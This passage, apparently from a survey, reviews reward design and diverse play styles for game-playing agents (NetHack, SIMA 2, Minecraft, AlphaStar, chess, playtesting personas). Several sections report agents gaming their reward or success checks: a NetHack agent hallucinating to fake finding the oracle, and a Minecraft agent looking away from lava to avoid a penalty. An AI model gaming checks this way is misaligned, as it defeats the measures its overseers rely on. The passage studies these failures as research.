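These results show that changing only the text can produce different play styles with the same game and training method. However, each test counted only the behaviour it encouraged, so it gives little idea of what else changed. The effect on descents was also small. For both the gold collector and the descender, the message with the highest reward was "In what direction?", which NetHack displays when an action such as opening a door needs a direction. The reward model had therefore learned something broader than the requested preference.

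### When the wording changed the strategy

The hardest task in the study was finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents given both Motif's reward and the game's reward succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, though almost none of them went past the first level.

The agent exploited a flaw in how the task checked for success. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its body, which made the agent hallucinate. A hallucinating agent sees monsters as other characters. If it then met a monster and survived without attacking it, the monster would sometimes look like the oracle. The software detected the oracle's symbol next to the agent and recorded a success.

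The agent trained only on the game's reward never found this trick, probably because it lacked the survival skills to reach it. With Motif, the agent learned those skills from Motif's reward, and the task's reward made the trick worth learning. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because rewards that each lead to sensible play on their own can lead to reward hacking when combined. Motif succeeded less often, but still did well, when the agent had to find the oracle without hallucinating.

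Rewording Llama 2's instructions also removed the trick. The new version had nearly the same meaning, but the agent trained with it went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The two versions gave similar results on the score task, so a designer who tested the wording only there would not have seen that it could change the agent's whole strategy on other tasks.

### A model that sets the tasks and scores them

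Many open-world games let players decide what to do, so a program needs tasks as well as rewards. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, used its Gemini models for both. SIMA 2 is an agent that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from human play and from tasks with hand-made tests for success, then practised in new games as follows:

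1. Gemini looks at the current situation and sets a task that the agent can probably achieve.
2. The agent attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter can give it more practice at weak skills.

SIMA Team calls the scoring model a "universal reward function" because it can score any task that a person or model can describe. The model needs no access to the game's internal data. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the results agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings, so people still influenced the scale.

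The main test was ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

The same scoring model produced both the training rewards and these results, so some of the improvement could come from the agent learning what that model scores highly. In a second test, which provides better evidence, the researchers told the trained agent which steps to take through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings, and it built a shelter within an hour. The agent without this training made much less progress. The training used only the agent's own attempts, with no new human recordings.

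SIMA 2 also practised in city scenes from Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. The agent improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural scenes it had not practised in. This suggests it learned some general skills, although most of these tasks involved finding and reaching objects.

Judging a task seems to need less skill than performing it. Gemini models without training on game controls completed only 3.2 to 7.0 per cent of tasks in the games SIMA 2 trained on, but the scores a similar model assigned were useful enough to train SIMA 2 in ASKA.

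A reward that applies to every game can still favour a style of play. SIMA 2's scoring instructions give credit for directness, which means avoiding unnecessary actions. Two attempts to reach a campfire could both succeed, but the one that explored on the way would get a lower score. This preference suits an assistant that follows instructions, but the agent could be a poor test player for a designer who wants to know what lies off the main path. The researchers also instructed the task setter to favour skills that advance the game, such as crafting and building.

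### What people still have to supply

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward code for Minecraft, but fixed the possible values in advance. Rewards were 1, 0 or −1 for outcomes such as success or death, and 0.1, 0 or −0.1 for progress along the way. A second copy of GPT-4 checked the code, and a third looked for the causes of failed attempts. People supplied the reward's inputs, including the distance to visible blocks, the player's health and changes in the inventory.

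With fixed reward sizes, the model doesn't have to tune weights, but reward hacking is still possible. Without discounting, ten steps of small rewards are worth as much as finding a diamond, and an attempt can last 60,000 steps. In one series of revisions, the first reward encouraged movement, so the agent moved back and forth. The next version rewarded new locations, but the agent kept dying in lava. GPT-4 then added a penalty for seeing lava, and the agent learned to look up or down so that the lava was out of view. After the camera angle was limited, the agent turned left or right instead and continued searching.

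Each correction came from watching the agent fail, much as when experts revise a reward by hand. The finished system obtained a diamond in 36.5 per cent of attempts at the full task, which includes gathering materials and making tools.

Game developers may prefer to keep a reward they already understand. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets OpenAI's o3 model change only the weights of a racing game's hand-written reward components, such as speed, leaving the road and position across the lane. A human expert did the same job for comparison. Both worked from written summaries of previous results and could not watch the car. The table shows the share of laps the agents completed.

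| Round | Model's weights | Expert's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | **12.4%** | 0.0% |
| 1 | **73.6%** | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | **66.0%** |
| 3 | 72.4% | **86.8%** |
| 4 | 76.8% | **93.6%** |
| 5 | **80.4%** | 26.0% |

The model improved sooner, while the expert reached the best result and then lost it by making another large change. A developer could keep the agent from round 4. The study had one expert and one game, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. Its approach is useful when a developer changes a track and the old weights stop working, but it can't reward anything that the hand-written components leave out.

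*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the Eureka loop more dependable by storing useful reward components in a pool so that later revisions don't lose them. The system weights each component partly by how closely its reward follows performance during training, and returns to an earlier pool if new versions do badly. On 17 robot tasks, it improved on the better of two earlier methods by an average of 25.2 per cent for one group of tasks and 6.6 per cent for the other, but it had the best average result on only six tasks. It still needs source code and a fitness measure.

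In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) removed both requirements. Their system writes its own performance measures from descriptions of the task and the machine being controlled. It matched or beat Eureka, but the average candidate reward function failed, so the researchers had to repeat the search to find good ones. A measure written by the same kind of model as the reward could contain the same mistakes. For example, if both give higher scores for having more pieces, the search will favor an agent that loses a game like Nothello.

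*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with styles of movement. Its system also searches without a fitness measure. A video model describes what is wrong with each trained robot's movement, and language models use the descriptions to choose which earlier reward to revise. The system keeps both failed and successful attempts, so a later revision can return to a promising version and try something else.

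A walking robot can meet the goal of moving forward with several gaits, such as a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, or a pace, in which legs on the same side do. The system produced both from written descriptions. For three less common movements, people preferred its robots to those of earlier methods 51 to 63 per cent of the time. It averaged 51.2 per cent on measures of correct leg movement for the same three movements. The average fell to 10.7 per cent without the record of earlier attempts, and to 1.9 per cent without both that record and the video feedback.

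The final evaluation also showed a weakness in model judges. Three video models rated the robots' style out of 5. They gave one earlier method 3.94 for its trot, although its measured score for that gait was 0 per cent, and 4.17 for another gait, the pace, although its measured score was only 7.5 per cent. A walk can look convincing even when the wrong legs move together, so an agent trained on such ratings could learn the wrong gait.

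The systems therefore differ mainly in where people's knowledge enters.

| System | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Task description, source code and usually a fitness measure |
| Gran Turismo system | Task description, explained game data and comments each round |
| Motif | Recorded play with text messages, and instructions for the judge |
| SIMA 2 | Human play for the first training, and a scoring guide adjusted to human preferences |
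| Auto MC-Reward | Task and game information, reward inputs and fixed reward sizes |
| Self-correcting shaping | Reward components, a goal and the choice of statistics |
| MLREF | Task description, source code and a fitness measure |
| ROOT | Description of the movement and information about the robot |

A description of the goal is the easiest of these to provide for a general game player, especially if the game comes with written rules. Source code and data with explanations are often unavailable, and relying on a person to comment on every round slows the process when there are many games. SIMA 2's scoring model avoids these requirements during practice but needs an agent that can already attempt simple tasks.

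It is also unclear how much these methods depend on familiar games. Much has been written about Minecraft, NetHack and Gran Turismo that a model could learn from. Klissarov and colleagues chose Llama 2 partly because a preliminary check showed that it had enough knowledge of NetHack. ASKA is a stronger test because it became available only in June 2024, although its gathering, crafting and fighting resemble those of the games SIMA 2 had trained on. A game with unfamiliar aims, in which collecting things or staying alive was a mistake, would show more clearly whether a model can judge play from the rules or relies on what is usually good in games.

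## Training agents for several play styles

A single reward tends to produce a single style, whoever writes it, so a designer who wants variety can train agents on several rewards. In the board game with two plans, agents trained only to win would all sacrifice. Suppose a designer instead trains ten agents to win and gives each a capture bonus drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The material plan is best when the bonus is above 0.02, which is true of 30 per cent of draws. If every agent finds its best policy, the group has about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 0.3¹⁰) of including both plans.

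### Altering the payoffs

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, developed a method of this kind for games with several players. They explain *reward randomisation* with the stag hunt. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag, which takes two people, or a hare. In one version they tested, a hunter receives:

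| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | −50 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 1 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both hunt hare. Suppose a hunter expects the partner to choose stag with probability p. Hunting stag is better when

4p − 50(1 − p) > 3p + 1(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 51/52, or about 98 per cent. If a lone stag hunter got 0 instead of −50, the threshold would be only 50 per cent.

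Tang and colleagues proved that, with these payoffs, ordinary training from random starting behaviour leads both players to hunt stag at most 3.8 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is therefore at most 32 per cent. If each attempt instead draws the four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, that chance rises to at least 99.4 per cent, because hunting stag is less risky in many of the altered games. The resulting pair can keep hunting stag under the true payoffs, since a player who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4.

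In larger games, the method has four steps:

1. People list the events that the reward depends on, each with a weight.
2. The program draws many sets of weights at random and trains a pair of agents on each.
3. It tests every pair on the game's true reward.
4. It trains the best pair further on the true reward.

The researchers tried this in Agar.io, where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can surround prey together, but the larger one may eat its partner. The random weights set the bonus for eating the partner and how much the two agents shared their rewards. The table shows average rewards over three runs for two versions, one of which penalises agents for losing mass.

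| Training | Penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents on the true reward | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| True reward plus random network distillation | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best pair on altered rewards | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Same method after step 4 | **4.3** | **8.9** |

Without the penalty, the altered rewards also produced strange strategies. In one, the smaller agent waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. In another, the agents took turns feeding parts of themselves to each other. Agents trained on the true reward never learned to cooperate in this version, even with the novelty bonus.

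The variety of strategies was also useful for training. In Monster-Hunt, a small grid game, Tang and colleagues trained one agent with partners that used different strategies. The agent then made about 21 joint catches per game with an unfamiliar partner that tended to hunt jointly. With one that only ate apples, it made fewer than three and mostly ate apples itself.

These games suit the method because each has a better equilibrium that ordinary training misses. The search also covers only the events on the list, although Tang and colleagues expect that list to be short for most games made by people. A designer who wants variety should also keep the pairs from step 2, because step 4 is meant to make the pairs stronger and can change how they play.

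### Rewarding skills that an observer can tell apart

Another approach needs no list of events. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained one policy to perform many *skills* without any reward from the task. Their method, DIAYN, gives the policy a randomly chosen skill number z at the start of each attempt. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state s and guesses which skill is running. The agent's reward is

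r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the chance of picking that skill in the first place. With two equally likely skills, a state that makes the discriminator 90 per cent sure of the right answer earns ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or 0.59. A state that tells it nothing earns 0, and one that makes it 90 per cent sure of the wrong skill earns −1.61. The agent also gets a bonus for acting as randomly as possible, so each skill has to move well away from the others to stay recognisable.

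Simulated robots trained this way learned to run forwards and backwards, hop and do flips. In two simple control tasks, some skills solved the task in different ways, though the agent had never received the task's reward.

DIAYN doesn't depend on an expert's view of which differences matter, but the discriminator may pick up trivial ones because, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, a slight difference in states is enough to distinguish two skills. In the corridor game, one skill could stay near the pit and the other near the exit, and the discriminator would tell them apart even if neither won. When Tang and colleagues used DIAYN to find starting strategies for Monster-Hunt, the final agents earned less than those from reward randomisation.

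*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) reports a similar problem in a pursuit game. A search for new policies covered much of the range of possible behaviour but didn't produce high-quality policies. A method for training agents in several good styles therefore has to reward strength as well as difference.

### Keeping the best agent of each type

An ordinary search for a strong agent would discard the material plan, because the sacrificial plan wins more often. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, keeps both by comparing each candidate only with others that behave similarly:

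1. A person chooses a few measures of behaviour, such as captures and game length, and divides their ranges into a grid of cells.
2. The program creates some random agents, tests them and puts each one in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. It picks a stored agent, changes it slightly and tests the new version.
4. If the new agent's cell is empty, or holds a worse agent, the new agent takes the place.

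After many rounds of steps 3 and 4, the grid holds the best agent found for each type of behaviour.

In *MAP-Elites to Generate a Team of Agents that Elicits Diverse Automated Gameplay*, Guerrero-Romero and Perez-Liebana (2021) applied this to three GVGAI games. They wrote five heuristics, for winning, exploring, trying new interactions, killing and collecting. Each agent was a search program that added up these heuristics using its own weights between 0 and 1, which MAP-Elites evolved. The table shows four agents from one grid for Zelda, where the player must take a key to a door while avoiding six monsters.

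| Agent | Games won | Monsters killed | Level explored | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 2.0 | 70% | 38 |
| 2 | 70% | 3.6 | 78% | 315 |
| 3 | 6% | 5.5 | 96% | 150 |
| 4 | 0% | 3.3 | 35% | 1,411 |

These agents clearly play differently. The study also gives direct evidence that adding a heuristic can widen play. In Butterflies, a game about catching insects, agents with heuristics for winning and exploring filled 10 cells of one grid. Adding the heuristic for trying new interactions raised that to 49.

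The agents in the grids aren't necessarily strong, however. When two agents fell into the same cell, the search kept the one that finished its games sooner, even if it lost. The method is also slow, because each candidate played 100 games to make sure it went into the right cell. Guerrero-Romero and Perez-Liebana acknowledge that someone still has to think of the heuristics, although theirs work in any GVGAI game that fits a few assumptions.

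Even an archive that keeps the highest scorer in each cell can contain many weak agents. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) used such an archive for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Each of three runs tested a million candidates and filled 310 or 311 of 400 cells, but the agents averaged about 10 points. The better agents had high values on both measures of behaviour, so many of the other cells held worse ways to play rather than real alternatives.

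Evolving agents through small random changes takes a lot of computation when the agents are large neural networks. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a small group of networks by gradient, and each network's reward depends on what the others do. On tasks where agents learn from screen images, it reports performance on par with standard training and much more varied behavior.

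Game studios may prefer to train agents one after another, which is simpler. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for the ice hockey game NHL 26, presents a method that does this. Once an agent has found a strategy, the method stops rewarding similar strategies for all later agents. If the first agent always scored with the same trick shot, for example, the second would have to find another way to score. The method trains agents in sequence partly because training diverse agents in parallel can be unstable. It was also meant to be usable by people without training in reinforcement learning.

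### AlphaStar's openings and opponents

In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army over about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent can get stuck in one style. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use air units badly at first and win less when it tries them, so ordinary exploration is very unlikely to teach it to use them.

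To preserve a variety of play styles, AlphaStar first learned to imitate players in the top 22 per cent from 971,000 recorded games. The researchers summarised the strategy in each game as the player's first 20 units and buildings, plus a list of everything the player made. AlphaStar then trained on the result of each match, with two extra rewards for following a strategy drawn from the recordings, one for matching the order in which the human player built things and the other for matching what the player built. Each extra reward applied a quarter of the time. Training also penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitation.

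In a smaller experiment on one map, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149. An agent that started from imitation and was trained with the penalty reached 1,400. Adding the recorded strategies raised the rating to 1,540, so rewarding particular styles made the agent stronger in this experiment.

AlphaStar also needed varied opponents. Its *league* had 12 agents in training, and regularly saved copies brought the total to almost 900. Three main agents tried to beat the whole league and played most often against the opponents they found hardest. If each opponent is weighted by 1 minus the agent's win rate against it, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time. The other nine agents were *exploiters*. Three looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six in the whole league. In the smaller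 experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 Elo.

Nobody had to specify how exploiters should differ, because any strategy that beat the existing agents was useful. But the method used a lot of computing power. Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips, or about 17,000 chip-days in total.

The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players with each of the game's three races. They chose their own strategies in those matches, so the ranking doesn't measure how many styles each agent could play at that level.

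### A team of chess players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, built variety into the finished program. They trained a version of AlphaZero as a team of ten players that share one network, with the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 learned only from winning and losing. The others also received this reward:

r = [1 − (D/L)³] × φ·(ψ − ψ′)

ψ records how often each piece stands on each square in the player's games, and ψ′ does the same for the most similar teammate. φ is the current position, so φ·(ψ − ψ′) is high when the position is more typical of the player than of the teammate. D is the distance between ψ and ψ′, and L is the distance the researchers wanted. At half that distance, the factor in square brackets is 0.875, which pushes the players apart. It is 0 at the target and −0.73 at 1.2 times the target, which pulls them back together, so players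 have no reason to play badly just to be different.

The ten players developed different habits. One often placed a bishop on the long diagonal, while another castled later than the rest and sometimes on the queenside. Across 3,233 opening positions, the players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they searched as much as in training. With far more search, the average fell to 1.65.

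This variety did not make the team weaker overall. The team played as many training games in total as an ordinary AlphaZero, yet player 0 was about 30 Elo stronger, and most of the others were also stronger than AlphaZero. Some players did better than player 0 in particular openings. When the researchers picked a player for each opening, the team's lead over AlphaZero grew to 50 Elo. This figure is somewhat inflated because they based each choice on other games against the same opponent from the same opening.

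Zahavy and colleagues also tested the team on puzzles designed or collected to defeat chess programs. They let every player search for a solution, then used the players' own evaluations to choose an answer. With the largest search, the team solved 9.16 per cent more than player 0 on a set of 200 hard puzzles, but the difference was below 2 per cent on the other four sets. Often, at least one player had the right answer but the selection rule picked a different one. In a separate test, teams of different players solved more puzzles than player 0 with the same number of attempts, so the gain didn't come only from extra attempts.

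Piece placement is a natural measure for chess, and using it doesn't require judging which placements are good. However, it would not distinguish between two players who used the same squares equally often in a different order.

### Personas for testing games

The strongest case for expert heuristics comes from designers who write several on purpose. Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, created four *procedural personas* for MiniDungeons 2, a game about reaching the exit of a dungeon. The Runner's score was

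closeness to exit − 0.01 × steps taken

and the other three used the same formula with different targets:

0.7 × share of targets reached + 0.3 × closeness to exit

The Monster Killer's targets were monsters, the Treasure Collector's were treasure, and the Completionist's were monsters, treasure and potions. Every persona lost 5 points for dying. The researchers evolved a separate rule for each persona to guide its look-ahead search. The table shows averages over 11 levels, with 50 attempts at each level.

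| Persona | Monsters killed | Treasure collected | Potions drunk | Reached exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 46% | 10% | 8% | **100%** |
| Monster Killer | **67%** | 7% | 4% | 73% |
| Treasure Collector | 59% | **35%** | **25%** | 54% |
| Completionist | 66% | 10% | 8% | **100%** |

A designer cannot see all of these ways through a level by using a single persona. The Treasure Collector ran out of time before reaching the exit in 46 per cent of attempts, but this can be useful information for someone testing the level. In one level, the Monster Killer and the Treasure Collector never reached the exit, while in another all four personas behaved much alike.

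The Completionist didn't play as its designers intended. It collected less than the Treasure Collector, and the search rule that evolved for it even discouraged opening treasure chests. In a level with seven treasures, each one adds 0.1 to the Treasure Collector's score. In a level with 20 objects of all kinds, each adds only 0.035 to the Completionist's score, so heading for the exit is often worth more. Experts made the same kind of mistake in Hungry Thirsty.

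Holmgård and colleagues chose the four personas from their own experience and intuition. A set like this can still leave out a style that no one on the team thought of, but it covers more styles than any single persona. A language model might not produce the same range without being asked to, since the rewards one wrote for Gran Turismo had much the same components.

### One agent with adjustable styles

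Training a separate agent for each persona is wasteful when they all need the same basic skills. Sony's researchers therefore put many styles into one agent. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, used the reward

r = task reward + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

where each r is a reward for one style and each θ is its weight. The agent receives the weights as part of its input and trains on many combinations, so a user can change its style after training. For Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the player fights robotic animals, the researchers wrote 18 style rewards, covering choices such as which weapon to use.

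Tang and colleagues had trained separate agents because a single agent trained on all their rewards lost its variety. Capobianco and colleagues took several steps to avoid this. In Horizon, they usually turned on one style at a time because many styles conflict and choosing all the weights independently worked poorly. They reused each recorded moment with four other randomly drawn sets of weights, recalculating the reward each time. They also separately stored the events important to each style so that common styles couldn't crowd out rare ones.

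The agents followed style requests closely while still doing their main task, but some styles made them weaker. In Gran Turismo, an agent that conserved its tyres drove more slowly, and in Horizon, one that used a weak weapon against a strong enemy won less often. The user can decide how much performance to give up for a style. Capobianco and colleagues also found that a negative weight could create a new style. When they rewarded tyre wear instead of penalising it, the car learned to drift around corners.

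Adjusting a weight gradually doesn't always change play gradually. In the board game with two plans, a user who slowly raised the capture bonus from 0 to 0.05 would see no change in play until the bonus reached 0.02, when play would change abruptly.

Some newer systems take the style from a written description. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) gives a language-model agent a text file describing a personality, such as one that avoids combat or tries to get rich by trading. Two agents with different files finished the same game by different routes and completed different quests. Each agent ran only once, so some of the difference could be chance. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) has a language model turn a persona into priorities for a fixed list of game heuristics, so the list still limits the possible styles.

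*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains one policy on 240 written personas for background characters and tests it on 60 others, whose occupations never appeared in training. This is closer to what a general system would need, because a designer could describe a new character without writing a new reward. But the characters are confined to a six-by-six grid and 20 possible actions, such as eating quickly or slowly, so the developers still decided in advance which differences the characters could show.

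### Differences that matter to players

A program can measure differences between agents that may mean little to a person. Lin and colleagues' playstyle distance could distinguish Atari agents that differed only in their random starting points, but no game designer would count those agents as separate types of player. The counts in the dungeon and Zelda studies are easier to understand, but they measure nearly the same things that the heuristics rewarded.

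The chess team provides better evidence. In eight popular openings where people tend to choose different moves, its players also chose different moves, all of which grandmasters play. AlphaStar's strategies came from human games. Both cases depend on a large community that has already worked out which styles are viable, and a new game has no such record.

Agents used for testing don't necessarily have to play like people. In later work, Guerrero-Romero and colleagues created agents with six types of behaviour in each of four GVGAI games, without requiring them to play like humans. They tried the agents on other levels and explored using them to find design flaws. An agent with an unnatural style is worth keeping for this purpose if it reaches a broken part of a level that the other agents miss.
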